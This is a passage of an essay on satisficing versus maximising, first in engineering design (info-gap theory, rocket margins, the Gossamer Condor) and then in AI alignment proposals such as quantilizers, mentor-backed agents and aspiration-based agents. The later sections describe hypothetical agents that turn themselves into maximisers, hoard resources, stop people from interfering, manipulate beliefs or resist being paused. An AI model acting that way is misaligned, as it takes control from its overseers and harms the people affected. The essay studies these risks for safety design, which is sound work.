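The mathematician Moshe Sniedovich is the most persistent critic of Ben-Haim's info-gap decision theory. Sniedovich (2007), in *The Art and Science of Modeling Decision-Making Under Severe Uncertainty*, proves that it is a case of the maximin rule, which the statistician Abraham Wald proposed in the 1940s and which picks the option with the best worst case. In the proof, the designer chooses a pump and a size of error, and an imaginary opponent then picks the most harmful error up to that size. If the pump still meets the requirement, the designer's score is the size she chose; otherwise it is zero. She scores highest by choosing the most robust pump. Ben-Haim had denied that his analysis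 was an ordinary worst-case analysis, because it sets no upper limit on the error and so has no worst case. He is right that there is no worst case across all errors, but there is one among the errors up to any given size, and Sniedovich's proof requires only that.

A more practical objection is that the method considers only values near the estimate. Suppose that a third pump, R, has an efficiency of 76%, except that it falls to 73% when the flow is between 5% and 7% away from the estimate. Against the requirement of 74%, R tolerates an error of 5%, so the method still chooses Q, which tolerates 8%. But if the flow is 20% away from the estimate, Q's efficiency is 68% and R's is 76%. Sniedovich proves that widening the range of possible flows would not change the method's choice. He concludes that the method does not account for severe uncertainty, because the estimate is then likely to be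 badly wrong.

His later *A bird's view of info-gap decision theory* equates the robustness measure with an older one, the radius of stability. The dispute also extends to theories of rational choice. Barry Schwartz, Ben-Haim and Cliff Dacso proposed robust satisficing as the standard for rational decisions when nobody can give meaningful probabilities, and *Reviews of publications on Info-Gap decision theory* (2010) disputes their argument.

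Sniedovich accepts that solid data and experience can justify an estimate, but he would then no longer call the uncertainty severe. Much ordinary engineering is like this. Engineers have good estimates of the loads on an office floor, so it is sensible to ask how far those loads could rise before a beam fails. The method is weakest for new kinds of structure, where the designer may not know which quantity to vary. The deck of the Tacoma Narrows Bridge could have tolerated a very large error in the steady wind load, but it failed by twisting.

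## How much search does a demanding specification require?

As in Simon's haystack example, a designer who only has to meet a requirement can usually stop searching sooner than one who wants the best design. She saves less searching as the requirement gets stricter, though. Suppose a catalogue lists 10,000 pumps and only the best one passes. A maximiser checks all 10,000, while a satisficer checks about 5,000 on average and ends up with the same pump. Engineering practice is therefore reassuring only about hard problems that many designs would solve.

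### Measuring search in bits

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer and researcher on AI alignment, suggested a way to measure how small a target a searcher has hit, in *Measuring Optimization Power* (Yudkowsky, 2008). Take the share of all candidates that are at least as good as the one the searcher found, and count how many times you would have to halve the whole set to get down to that share. For a requirement, the candidates that count are those that pass:

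bits = −log₂(share of candidates that pass)

If one design in 100 passes, the target is 6.6 bits. One in a million is about 20 bits, and one in 10³⁰ is about 100. Each extra bit doubles the number of random draws a designer should expect to make. A computer that checked a billion designs a second would take about a thousandth of a second to hit a 20-bit target and about 32 trillion years to hit a 100-bit target.

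A small increase in the requirement can add many bits. In the earlier pump example, where efficiencies follow a bell curve, requiring 79.5% gave a target of 20 bits. Requiring 85% would give about 45 bits, which would multiply the expected number of checks by about 31 million.

The count also depends on where the candidates come from. Suppose an engineer chooses a size for each of the 20 bars in a roof truss from a catalogue of 30 sizes. There are 30²⁰ combinations, or about 3.5 × 10²⁹. If the client sets the weight limit at the weight of the lightest truss that is strong enough, only one combination passes, and the target is 98 bits. If the limit lets every bar be one size heavier than necessary, at least 2²⁰ combinations pass, about a million, and the target falls to 78 bits or fewer.

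Now suppose the engineer knows from experience which three sizes are plausible for each member. She has only 3²⁰ combinations to consider, about 3.5 billion, so even with the strictest limit her target is 32 bits, 66 fewer than without that experience.

She can do better still by finding the lightest adequate size for one member at a time, because the force in each member of a simple truss hardly depends on the sizes of the others. This takes at most 20 × 30 = 600 checks. A 98-bit target therefore requires an astronomically large search only if each check covers the whole truss and doesn't indicate what to change.

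A commenter on Yudkowsky's *Measuring Optimization Power* raised a similar objection by comparing two tasks that each require an output of ten million binary digits. The first is to make all the digits the same. Only two strings qualify, so the target is 9,999,999 bits, yet a few lines of code can produce one. The second is to encode a pleasant song. Far more strings qualify, but most people would find the task harder. Yudkowsky replied that the first task seems easy because a person sees the short program at once, and that it would be harder than the second for someone who could only try strings at random. He was measuring the size of the target, not "how much effort something takes". He also accepted that nobody can calculate the exact figure for most real problems. Bits are therefore most useful to engineers for thinking about how much knowledge or feedback a search needs to finish.

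### Normal and radical design

The American aeronautical engineer Walter Vincenti distinguished two kinds of design by how much the designer already knows at the start. In normal design, engineers vary a type of product that they already know works. Before the jet age, the designer of an aircraft engine took for granted that it would have pistons, burn petrol and run on a four-stroke cycle. The layout of the cylinders was also largely settled, with a ring for air-cooled engines and straight rows for liquid-cooled ones. Making the engine lighter, more powerful or more fuel-efficient could still be very demanding. The pioneers of the jet engine were doing radical design, in which the designer can't take for granted the device's basic arrangement or how it works.

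In normal design, engineers inherit most of the bits from tradition. According to Wikipedia's article on Vincenti's *What Engineers Know and How They Know It*, all five case studies in the book concern normal design, mostly details such as the shape of a wing or a type of rivet, so they offer little evidence about how much search radical design takes.

The knowledge that makes normal design quick can also mislead, as it misled the designers of the Tacoma Narrows Bridge.

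Norman and Verganti, in *Incremental and Radical Innovation*, picture possible products as a landscape in which height stands for quality. In incremental design, the designer climbs the hill she is already on. If a requirement lies above the top of that hill, no refinement of the current design will meet it. She has to find a higher hill, and she may not know whether one exists.

### A rocket with nothing to spare

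Rockets show how physics can make a feasible set thin. The rocket equation relates the speed a rocket gains to the share of its mass that it burns:

lift-off mass ÷ final mass = e^(speed gained ÷ exhaust speed)

Orbital speed is about 7.8 km/s, but a rocket also loses speed to gravity and air resistance on the climb, so CosmosCalc's *The Brutal Arithmetic of Leaving Earth* uses a total of 9.4 km/s. Engineers usually state exhaust speed as specific impulse, which is the exhaust speed divided by the acceleration due to gravity. A good kerosene engine reaches about 350 seconds, or 3.43 km/s. The ratio of lift-off mass to mass without propellant is then e^(9.4/3.43) ≈ 15.5, so only about 6.5% of the lift-off mass is left for everything except propellant.

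The University of Maryland's *Rocket Performance* divides this remainder into the payload fraction and the inert fraction, which covers tanks, engines and other structure. Suppose the structure of a 500-tonne rocket designed with a safety factor of 1.4 takes up 5% of its lift-off mass. That leaves about 1.5%, or 7.3 tonnes, for the payload. If the structure's weight rises in proportion to the safety factor, a factor of 2 raises its share to 5 × 2/1.4 ≈ 7.1%. That is more than the whole remainder, so the rocket couldn't reach orbit even without a payload.

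| Safety factor | Structure, one stage (% of lift-off mass) | Payload, one stage (tonnes) | Payload, two stages (tonnes) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.25 | 4.5 | 10.0 | 23.9 |
| 1.4 | 5.0 | 7.3 | 23.0 |
| 1.5 | 5.4 | 5.5 | 22.4 |
| 1.8 | 6.4 | 0.2 | 20.6 |
| 2.0 | 7.1 | None | 19.5 |

Proportional growth is a fair assumption for tank walls but overstates the growth of engines and plumbing. With the gentler formula that Zipay and colleagues use for aeroplanes, a factor of 2 would leave a payload of 1.3 tonnes. That is still a loss of more than 80%, so the rocket's designers would be under great pressure to cut the safety factor, whereas an engineer whose steel beam is too weak can choose the next size up.

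The last column is for a rocket that drops its first set of tanks and engines halfway through the speed gain. The calculation assumes the same ratio of structure to propellant in each stage and ignores the extra weight of a second set of engines. Though rough, it shows why nearly all launchers have stages. With two stages, a safety factor of 2 reduces the payload by only 3.5 tonnes out of 23.

The difference is just as large in bits. Suppose the structures an engineering team can think of, all with a safety factor of 1.4, have normally distributed masses, averaging 8% of a single-stage rocket's lift-off mass with a standard deviation of half a percentage point. To carry 7.3 tonnes in one stage, the team needs a structure of 5%, six standard deviations lighter than average. About one candidate in a billion is that light, so the target is 30 bits. With two stages, the team's average structure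 carries about 18 tonnes, so nearly every candidate meets the same 7.3-tonne requirement and the target is close to zero bits.

Some engineers have nevertheless tried to build single-stage launchers, because a vehicle that comes back whole might be cheaper to reuse. *The Cold Equations of Spaceflight* (2005), an opinion piece, calls these projects fantasies. It puts the propellant share at 92% even with hydrogen, which gives a higher exhaust speed. But the equation only determines that 8% is left for everything else. Whether a structure, engines and a useful payload can fit within that 8% depends on materials and ingenuity, so the projects' failures are evidence that the feasible set is small, but they don't prove that it is empty.

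### The Kremer Prize

In 1959 the British industrialist Henry Kremer offered a prize for human-powered flight. According to Monroe's *Pedaling Through The Sky*, the aircraft had to take off unassisted, fly a figure of eight around two pylons half a mile apart, and be 10 feet up at the start and finish. Nobody managed it for 18 years, and few people believed that anyone would. Several English teams built refined aircraft that a strong cyclist could get into the air. But by early 1977 no human-powered aircraft had turned even 90 degrees, according to a case study by James Burke, a member of the winning team, reprinted in SoarTech (1987), a journal for builders of model sailplanes.

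The winner was Paul MacCready, an American aeronautical engineer and former world gliding champion. On 23 August 1977, at Shafter in California, the cyclist Bryan Allen pedalled MacCready's Gossamer Condor around the course. The flight lasted 7 minutes and 27.5 seconds from take-off to landing, according to *Gossamer Condor*, a page from MacCready's company, AeroVironment. *40 years ago today* (2017), from the world air sports federation (FAI), gives 6 minutes 22 seconds for the course.

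MacCready started with designs like the English ones and got no further than they had. In *Human-Powered Flight* (MacCready and Langford, 1998), a lecture at MIT, he recalled that he gave up for a while, then found the answer on holiday while comparing the flight of birds, hang gliders and sailplanes. If a wing gets bigger but no heavier, it can fly more slowly and needs less power, even if it is ugly.

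The arithmetic explains why others had missed this. The power needed for level flight is

power = weight × speed ÷ lift-to-drag ratio

A cyclist can keep up about 0.35 horsepower, or 260 watts, for several minutes. The Condor and its pilot weighed about 94 kg (921 newtons) and flew at about 10 mph (4.5 metres per second), so they needed a lift-to-drag ratio of at least 921 × 4.5/260 ≈ 16. At twice the speed they would have needed 32. *Gossamer Condor* (Lambie, 1978), another account by a team member, reports that all the earlier analyses put the minimum ratio at 30. That was about right for an aircraft that flew twice as fast, as previous ones did, but the rules didn't require speed. Lambie puts the Condor's actual ratio at about 10, which is hard to reconcile with his own figure of 0.35 horsepower.

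The rules also didn't require much of what aircraft designers usually have to provide. An aircraft that never flies much above 10 feet doesn't need to be strong, and Lambie says that the team designed the wing for only 1.5 times the force of gravity. The Condor needed a huge hangar, and Burke thought that a moderate gust would probably have destroyed it. MacCready accepted these weaknesses because he only wanted to win. He had guaranteed a $100,000 loan that the borrower couldn't repay, and the £50,000 prize was worth about as much. He said that the designers of a human-powered aircraft in the 1930s, which he remembered as Italian, had less freedom because they had to meet the strength rules for ordinary aircraft.

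### Hard search or an easier problem?

Reframing the problem did not solve it at once. The first version was flying about two months after MacCready's idea, but its best flight lasted two and a half minutes, and at its speed the course would have taken at least nine. It also wouldn't turn. The team tried spoilers, ailerons, rudders, a sail on top and a tail at the back, and abandoned most of them.

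The cause was the air that the enormous wing had to move whenever it tilted. Lambie gives the weight of this air as about 600 pounds, compared with about 220 for the aircraft and pilot. Computer models showed that the usual controls wouldn't work but didn't reveal any that would. MacCready then pushed a pair of sticks in the Condor's proportions around a swimming pool, where the dense water exaggerated the effect, and said he had the main answers in five minutes. The final aircraft had a tapered wing and a control that twisted the inner half of the wing upward in a turn, the opposite of normal practice. Burke writes that success also depended on many small performance gains, which the team worked out patiently over the whole project. Lambie thought the details took ten times as long as the team had expected.

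The Condor team did have to search for a design, but it could recover quickly from failures. Burke mentions hundreds of flights and many crashes, and names slow flight and quick repair as the keys to the Condor's success. MacCready said that when a landing broke a tube, his team could tape a broom handle in its place and fly again within five minutes, while a similar accident would have grounded an English team for about six months, limiting it to about two such accidents a year.

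A few hundred blind trials would be enough only for a target of about 8 bits, which roughly one design in 256 would meet. Either a fair share of large, slow aircraft could have won or the team learned a lot from each flight, and probably both. The prize was pass or fail, but flight times rose from 40 seconds to two and a half minutes and then to five, so the team could tell which changes helped long before any aircraft passed. They worked to maximise endurance until they reached the threshold, then stopped. The speaker in a lecture published by the Royal Aeronautical Society, RAeS (2016), estimated that cleaning up the Condor could still have improved its performance considerably.

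Choosing the easier form of the problem was also part of the search, and perhaps the harder part. Bits add up across successive choices. If one basic layout in 30 can win (4.9 bits), and one version in 300 of that layout does win (8.2 bits), then one candidate in 9,000 wins (13.1 bits). A team that starts with the right layout has only 8.2 bits of search left. Nobody knows the actual numbers for the Kremer Prize, but the teams that kept refining fast, complex aircraft may have been searching among designs that could not win.

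MacCready also drew on experience when he chose his layout. He had built indoor model aircraft that weighed about a gram, flown hang gliders with his sons and followed races between streamlined bicycles. The Condor was a radical design in that it flew in what *Aerodynamics of Flight at Speeds Under 5m/s* (Lissaman, Jex and MacCready, 1979) calls a "relatively unexplored flight realm", but he assembled it largely from ideas that hobbyists already understood.

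Once the type existed, much harder specifications could be met. Kremer offered £100,000 for a flight across the English Channel, which MacCready said Kremer expected to take another 18 years. Allen made the crossing less than two years later, in June 1979. MacCready's new aircraft, the Gossamer Albatross, had carbon-fibre tubes, a more accurate wing and a better propeller, but he said it needed no new ideas in aerodynamics. This was normal design, but it still required a sponsor and a larger team.

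The prize rules were a proxy too, and the Condor won without coming any closer to a practical aircraft. Kremer's later speed prizes aimed at smaller, more practical ones. MacCready and Langford describe a 1,500-metre course that pilots had to fly in under three minutes, which required an average speed of at least about 19 mph. That requirement ruled out the large, slow design that had made the first prize winnable.

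### Which problems have room?

A problem tends to have many feasible designs when the designer can compromise on some quantity. An ordinary floor beam can be heavier than necessary, and the Condor could be slow, fragile and enormous. Checking parts separately, as with the truss, shortens the search but doesn't increase the number of designs that pass.

Feasible sets tend to be small when several requirements draw on one fixed budget, as strength and payload do in a single-stage rocket. Competition can also shrink them. Beating the best of 1,000 random designs that a rival has checked is a target of 10 bits, and beating the best of a million is a target of 20. A requirement to be "better than anything on the market" behaves like an aspiration level that can only rise, so a firm that has to meet it is effectively maximising.

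When very few designs meet a requirement, a satisficer is also more likely to accept a bad design that passes the check by mistake. If one design in a million truly meets the requirement and the check wrongly passes one bad design in 1,000, about 1,000 bad designs pass for every good one. For the first design that passes to be as likely good as bad, the check must wrongly pass only about one bad design in a million. A quantilizer, which picks at random from the best fraction of a trusted distribution, will also rarely hit a target much smaller than that fraction.

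Before anyone has met a specification, it is hard to tell whether few designs would meet it, none would, or many would but people have approached the problem in the wrong way. Past failures are weak evidence. Monroe mentions dozens of human-powered aircraft over 50 years. If 40 independent attempts had all failed, the share of designs that could win might still have been as high as 7%, since at that share all 40 would fail about 5% of the time (0.93⁴⁰ ≈ 0.05). The real attempts weren't independent, because designers learned from each other and made similar choices, so their failures were even weaker evidence about untried designs.

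Calculations are better evidence, but only for the designs they cover. The rocket equation applies to every single-stage rocket with a given exhaust speed, but it doesn't rule out adding a second stage. The minimum lift-to-drag ratio of 30 depended on an assumption about speed that designers had stopped noticing, so it looked as general as the rocket equation.

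## How could an AI agent be built to satisfice?

Engineers settle for a good enough design partly because time and money run out and a code sets the standard it must meet. An AI agent, a program that chooses its own actions in pursuit of a goal, has no such limits unless its designers build them in. Alignment researchers want agents to pursue a goal adequately without pushing it to extremes, which they call mild optimisation. *Mild optimization*, an entry on Arbital, a website that explains mathematics and AI alignment, gives the example of an agent whose task is to paint one car pink. A mild optimiser would paint one car and then stop.

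### A goal that is either met or not

The simplest design gives the agent what looks like a threshold goal, with a score of 1 if at least one car is pink and 0 otherwise. The agent can never be certain that a car is pink, so it maximises the probability that one is. Arbital points out that it would rank a plan with a 0.9999 chance of success above one with a 0.999 chance. The designer who cared only whether the beam held had the same problem, and so preferred a 400 kNm beam to any weaker one.

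The agent could add a second coat, install a camera to check the colour, and paint a thousand spare cars in case the first one burns. Each precaution raises the probability of success by less than the one before, but the gain never reaches zero. Arbital concludes that if a little more energy always improves the outcome slightly, the agent will use all the energy it can get.

The designers could subtract a penalty for effort from the agent's score. Suppose a pink car is worth 1 and each precaution carries a penalty of 0.0005. Raising the probability of a pink car from 0.999 to 0.9999 gains 0.0009, so the agent takes that precaution. Going from 0.9999 to 0.99999 gains only 0.00009, so it stops. This is Schmidtz's cost-counting optimiser again, and it behaves well only if the designers have set a penalty for everything the agent might use up or damage, because it has no reason to spare anything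 they leave out.

Designers could also tell the agent to keep its side effects as small as possible. Arbital describes this as useful but not enough, because an agent that minimises its impact will search for strange ways to reduce it even in the twentieth decimal place. If the measure of impact has a flaw, the agent is likely to find it.

Structural engineers avoid the problem because their codes set a target reliability, and they can stop once they reach it. The painting agent's designers could set a similar target and have the agent accept any plan with at least, say, a 0.95 chance of success.

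### Accepting any plan above a threshold

An agent that accepts any plan with at least a 0.95 chance of producing a pink car may choose an ordinary plan. It may also choose one with a 0.99999999 chance, however many resources that plan uses, because the rule sets no upper limit. Structural codes also set a minimum strength without a maximum, and the client's budget rules out absurdly strong beams.

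The plan the agent picks depends on the order in which it considers the options, just as the engineer's choice between beams C and D did. An engineer usually thinks of a familiar design first, but a program that searches differently might come across an extreme plan first.

The best-known objection to such agents is about what they might turn into. Armstrong (2011), in *Satisficers want to become maximisers*, considers an agent that can rewrite its own program. Stuart Armstrong, then a researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, uses U for the quantity that the agent is meant to produce and compares two cases:

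expected U with an agent that maximises U ≥ expected U with an agent that satisfices U

A satisficer can't do better on average than a maximiser, which always takes the decision with the highest expected U. (Armstrong makes an exception for cases in which others punish an agent for being a maximiser.) If a satisficer has a plan that reaches its threshold, a maximiser in its place would reach the threshold too, so becoming a maximiser is also an acceptable plan. It may be the easiest one to find, since a short change to the program could replace a lot of detailed planning.

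The inequality shows that the agent may become a maximiser, but not that it will. Several readers challenged Armstrong on this, and one gave an example in which becoming a maximiser is the agent's only acceptable choice. A game show contestant has a target of 9 paperclips on average. The host tosses a coin. If she loses, she gets 8 paperclips. If she wins, he offers her 9, but she can refuse them and take 10 instead. She knows that as a satisficer she would accept the 9, so before the toss she can expect only (8 + 9)/2 = 8.5. As a maximiser she would refuse the 9 and take 10, so she could expect (8 + 10)/2 = 9. She can therefore reach her target only by becoming a maximiser.

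The example depends on her deciding one step at a time. If she could choose a whole strategy before the toss and stick to it, she would plan to refuse the 9. Armstrong answered that such an agent often already behaves like a maximiser. Another reader replied that this is true only when the target is hard to reach, because if several strategies meet it, the agent can still choose among them.

An agent can also meet a target for the average by taking an extreme gamble. A 1 in 10¹⁰⁰ chance of making 10¹⁰¹ paperclips gives 10 on average, so it meets a target of 9, although the agent would almost certainly end up with none. The designers can prevent this by counting no more than 9 paperclips in any outcome. But then the average reaches 9 only if the agent is certain to make at least 9, and an agent that maximizes this average has the same problem as the car painter.

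Arbital sums up the difficulty by calling satisficing "reflectively consistent" but not "reflectively stable". A way of making decisions is reflectively consistent if an agent that uses it would approve of continuing to use it, and reflectively stable if the agent would also reject the alternatives. A satisficer would accept a future in which it, or an agent it builds, keeps satisficing, but it would equally accept one in which it has handed the job to a maximiser.

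Engineers do something similar whenever they give a problem to optimisation software. An engineer who needs a wing with a drag coefficient below some limit doesn't care whether the program stops at the limit or goes on to the minimum, as Drela's algorithm did. But she can check the shape before anyone builds it, and the program stops running when it has finished.

A rule against building maximisers would be hard to write. Arbital notes that even a thermostat pushes one part of the world towards a particular state, so the rule would have to specify which such devices count. The problem also applies to people. A clever enough person who wants to save effort might build a powerful AI to do her work, since building it would take only limited effort.

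Armstrong's argument doesn't apply to an agent with a fixed program and a fixed list of options, such as the satisficing learners that researchers have built for bandit problems. The algorithm in *Neural Risk-sensitive Satisficing in Contextual Bandits* (2025) tracks how far its rewards fall short of its aspiration level rather than of the best possible reward, which it can't observe. It can only choose which option to try next, so it can't hand the job to anything else.

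### Quantilizers

Jessica Taylor, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed a different way to limit an agent. Her agent, the quantilizer, starts from a trusted distribution, which assigns each possible action a probability, such as how likely a human expert would be to take it. According to MIRI's announcement of her work, *New paper* (2015), the quantilizer ranks the actions by expected utility, keeps the top fraction q of the distribution, and picks one of those actions at random.

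Suppose 100 experienced engineers each submit a design for a bracket, and a quantilizer estimates how good each design is. With q = 0.1, it picks one of the ten highest-scoring designs at random. Suppose also that one of the 100 designs has a hidden flaw that raises its score. Someone who picked from all 100 at random would choose the flawed design 1 time in 100, and the quantilizer would choose it at most 1 time in 10. A maximiser would choose it every time if it had the highest score.

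The same reasoning gives a general limit. A quantilizer never picks an action more than 1/q times as often as the trusted distribution does, so if harm is never negative,

expected harm ≤ (1/q) × expected harm of the trusted distribution

If experts cause an accident once in 1,000,000 actions, an agent with q = 0.01 causes it at most once in 10,000. This limit holds for any accident, however badly the designers specified the utility, so they don't need to know in advance what might go wrong.

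If no action may become more than 1/q times as likely as it was, an agent gets the most utility by giving the best action all the probability allowed, then the next best, and so on until the probabilities add up to 1, which is what a quantilizer does. *When to use quantilization* (Carey, 2019) goes through Taylor's proof that no other rule with the same limit scores better.

Quantilizers also partly solve Armstrong's problem. If trusted experts almost never hand their decisions to a maximiser, a quantilizer will rarely do so, even where that would give it a higher score. But this depends on whom the designers trust. Chip designers and aerodynamicists use optimisers every day, so an agent that learned from them would too.

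The price is that a quantilizer can do only what trusted people might have done anyway. MIRI's announcement says that the results depend strongly on how the designers specify the distribution. The table assumes that experts cause harm once in a million actions, and that the actions that meet the specification are the ones with the highest scores:

| q | Limit on the chance of harm | Chance of success if 1 trusted action in 1,000 works | Chance of success if 1 trusted action in 10¹² works |
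|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1 in 100,000 | 1% | 1 in 10¹¹ |
| 0.01 | 1 in 10,000 | 10% | 1 in 10¹⁰ |
| 0.001 | 1 in 1,000 | 100% | 1 in 10⁹ |
| 10⁻⁶ | None | 100% | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| 10⁻¹² | None | 100% | 100% |

For the easier specification, q = 0.001 is a good tradeoff. For the harder one, the agent almost never succeeds until q is so small that the limit on harm exceeds 1 and is meaningless. Lowering q multiplies the chance of success and the limit on harm by the same factor, so it helps only when the experts' actions include far more successful ones than harmful ones. Using the previous section's measure, q = 0.01 allows the agent about 6.6 bits of search beyond what the experts know, while the harder specification needs about 40.

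The limit is a worst case, so a quantilizer with q = 10⁻¹² might do no harm if the one action that works happens to be safe. But the designers would then be relying on that action being safe, as they would with a maximiser, because the trusted distribution no longer protects them.

A prescriptive code similarly keeps designers to methods with a good record. If the trusted distribution had come from the designers of human-powered aircraft before 1976, a quantilizer would have been very unlikely to sample anything like the Gossamer Condor. MacCready's team gave up the protection of established practice and relied instead on crashes being cheap to repair.

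Many small decisions can also undo the limit. Suppose an expert takes a certain kind of risky step one time in ten, and six such steps in a row cause an accident. If the steps are independent, she takes all six in one sequence out of a million. An agent that applies q = 0.1 separately at each step, and scores the risky step highest each time, will take all six. It is still at most 10 times as likely as the expert to take any one risky step, but it is 10⁶ times as likely to take all six. MIRI's announcement lists repeated games among the cases that quantilizers handle badly. *Quantilal control for finite MDPs* (Kosoy, 2018) extends the idea to sequences of decisions and gives an algorithm that finds the right policy in polynomial time, so the computation is not fundamentally harder than ordinary optimisation.

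Designers can approximate a quantilizer by drawing N actions from the trusted distribution and taking the best, a method that *Explained Simply* describes as simpler and almost as good. An action can be chosen only if it is drawn, so taking the best of 100 makes no action more than 100 times as likely, the same limit as for a quantilizer with q = 0.01. According to the same post, developers who train language models on human ratings usually add a penalty for moving away from the original model. But that penalty measures the average distance between the two models and doesn't limit how much more likely each action becomes. Raising the probability of one action from 1 in a million to 1 in 1,000 makes it 1,000 times as likely but adds only about 0.006 to the distance. How to train an agent that really quantilizes is an open problem, according to a comment on the newsletter of Forethought, a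 research organisation.

Ebtekar and Cohen (2026), in *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents*, also rely on trusted people. Their agent learns from rewards between 0 and 1, but its designers make it treat a very large loss as possible. After a long run of good rewards, it avoids unfamiliar plans because they might bring that loss. Suppose the loss is 1,000 and a familiar plan gives 0.9. A new plan that promises a reward of 1 but has, in the agent's estimate, a 1 in 1,000 chance of the loss is worth 0.999 − 1 = −0.001, so the agent sticks with the familiar one. If the value it expects falls below a fixed threshold, a human mentor takes over. Ebtekar and Cohen prove that the agent's average performance catches up with that of its best mentor. They also prove that the agent, acting on its own, won't cause any event that a simple enough program can recognise unless a mentor has caused it before.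 This guarantee is stronger than a limit on how often a harmful event happens, but how much safety it provides depends on how careful the mentors are.

### Aiming at a target

The remaining proposal drops the idea that more is better. Heitzig, a mathematician at the Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research, leads SatisfIA, a project on agents that try to hit a target value or range, which the team calls an aspiration. In *[Aspiration-based designs] 1. Informal introduction*, the team argues for this approach on the grounds that it may be impossible to write an objective that is safe to maximise. The team also assumes that programmers must write the agent's decision rule by hand and keep it separate from the agent's model of the world, which rules out building the agent as a single neural network that learns what to do.

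The basic version is in *[Aspiration-based designs] 2. Formal framework, basic algorithm*. The agent has a model that predicts what each action leads to, and a quantity that it should bring to a given value on average. At each step it does the following:

1. For each action, it works out the lowest and highest average total it could still reach afterwards.
2. It gives each action its own target, which is the overall target if that lies within the action's range and the nearest end of the range if not.
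3. It picks one action whose target is no higher than the overall target and one whose target is no lower.
4. It chooses between the two at random, with probabilities that make their targets average out to the overall target.
5. After acting, it sets a new target at the same relative position in the range that is now open to it.

In the worked example, a household robot has a target of 2.5 apples on average. It can stay at home and get none, or walk to the market and buy three or six, so the range for walking is 3 to 6. It can also take a bus that gets there in time only two times out of three, so the range for the bus is 2 to 4 on average.

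If the robot considers staying and walking, their targets are 0 and 3, so it walks with probability 5/6 and buys three apples, for an average of 2.5. If it considers staying and the bus, it takes the bus, because the target of 2.5 lies within the bus's range of 2 to 4. The target is a quarter of the way from 2 to 4, so if the robot reaches the market, its new target is a quarter of the way from 3 to 6, or 3.75. It then buys three apples with probability 3/4 and six with probability 1/4. Since it reaches the market two times out of three, it gets 2/3 × 3.75 = 2.5 apples on average.

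The team proves that the average always comes out right if the model is accurate and the target was within reach at the start. But the proof doesn't cover how the agent gets there. A much cruder rule, maximising throughout with some probability and minimising throughout otherwise, has the same guarantee. In the team's example, an agent has to restore the Earth's pre-industrial temperature. Under the crude rule, it might choose at random between an ice age and runaway warming, with the odds set so that the average is right.

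An average is a poor standard for most engineering too. If beams only had to have an average capacity of 150 kNm, a builder could buy equal numbers of beam A (90 kNm) and beam D (210 kNm), and half the beams would fail under the expected load of 100 kNm. Engineers therefore apply most requirements to each part. A machinist making shafts 50 mm across, give or take 0.02 mm, can't make up for one that is too thick with one that is too thin.

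*Non-maximizing policies that fulfill multi-criterion aspirations in expectation*, by Simon Dima, Simon Fischer, Heitzig and Joss Oliver, deals with part of this by letting the agent aim at several quantities at once, which can include the probabilities of events. The designers could ask for at least a 0.95 chance of success and at most a 0.0001 chance of damaging something. Of all these proposals, this comes closest to a structural code, since it sets both how sure the agent must be of success and how much risk it may run.

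With many quantities, it would take too long to work out everything the agent could achieve. The algorithm therefore considers only the results that the agent can achieve by mixing a few extreme plans. It uses one more plan than there are quantities, so it needs four for apples, pears and money. This excludes some results that the agent could have achieved, but the agent can still meet every target that remains. Dima and colleagues show that the time needed to prepare for a task grows in proportion to the number of possible steps in the model. They tested the search for the extreme plans only in small random environments, and conjecture that it will stay fast in others.

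The agent can move away from maximising even when its goal only sets a minimum. Suppose there is an equal chance that the agent can get up to 8 units of something or only up to 2, so it can average at most 5. Its goal is to average at least 4, which gives a target range of 4 to 5. The algorithm then makes it aim for 6.7 to 7.7 units when it could get up to 8.

### Unsafe ways to reach a target

Many plans can meet a given target, so the agent needs a way to choose among them. Dima and colleagues write that choosing an adequate action at random can itself be a safety measure, because a random action is "very unlikely to be special in a harmful way". Heitzig, one of those colleagues, was more doubtful in a reply to a critic, where he wrote that unsafe ways of reaching a goal might not be rare enough for a random choice to avoid them. If 1% of the plans that reach a target are dangerous, an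 agent that picks at random in each of 100 tasks has a 63% chance of picking a dangerous one at least once (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰).

Dima and colleagues therefore want the agent to favour safer plans among those that meet the target, judged by general measures that don't depend on the details of human values. One measure is how unpredictable the agent could make the world from its present position if it malfunctioned. Another is how far its behaviour departs from a default, such as what people normally do in the same task. The default plays much the same role as a quantilizer's trusted distribution. Because these measures are proxies, a thorough search may find their flaws, so the team advises against minimising any of them outright and suggests making actions with worse scores less likely without excluding them.

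The critic whom Heitzig answered thought the problem was conflicting goals, not maximising. An agent that needs to make only a few trillion paperclips may still conflict with people who object, and it may decide that the surest way to finish is to stop them from interfering. Heitzig agreed that this is a serious problem. He answered that the agent should refuse such a task, and that people might have to approve the plans of the most powerful systems. Engineering codes have a similar gap, because they specify how strong a dam must be but leave the decision to build it to some other authority.

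Armstrong's problem also remains. The agent doesn't maximise, but a plan to get someone else to maximise might still meet its target. The SatisfIA team considers that question beyond the project's scope for now.

### What the research has produced

The team first tried to have agents learn to hit a target by trial and error. Dumas and Heitzig (2023) got promising results on bandit problems in *Aspiration-based Q-Learning*, but the project soon ran into difficulties that had more to do with the learning algorithms than with targets. Heitzig then switched to agents that plan with a model they already have. That work led to the paper on several quantities, published in 2025 in the proceedings of a conference on algorithmic decision theory. Its results are proofs and small numerical experiments in settings where the agent knows every possible state and the probability of each transition between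 states, and nobody has such a model for a real engineering problem.

Heitzig has since turned to agents that maximise, but only softly. *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* (2025) describes an agent that tries to increase people's power to reach their own goals, whatever those are. In a simulated grid world it behaved much as its designers hoped, but they list possible side effects, including manipulating what people believe and sometimes refusing to let anyone pause it. They say it isn't clear whether these effects are undesirable, since the agent would cause them only where they increased human power overall by its own measure, but this is less reassuring if the measure might be wrong.

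*A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (2026) explains how strictly an agent should maximise. The agent picks each action with a probability proportional to 2^(β × score), where the score estimates how much power the action leaves people in the long run. If one action scores 1 point higher than another, the agent is twice as likely to take it when β is 1 and 1,024 times as likely when β is 10. As β grows, the agent behaves more like a maximiser.

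If β is too low, the agent will often take actions that its own measure rates as harmful. If β is too high, the agent will seek out actions that seem good only because the model is wrong or the measure leaves out part of what power means to people. The paper also considers using the measure as a constraint that human power must never fall below its starting level, but warns that there might be no plan that satisfies it.

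Designers have to choose β by weighing these two risks. Code committees face a similar choice when they set a target reliability, but they can calculate how reliable existing buildings are and look up how many have fallen down. There is no such record yet for agents of this kind.

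## Would AI systems that solve engineering problems stop at good enough?

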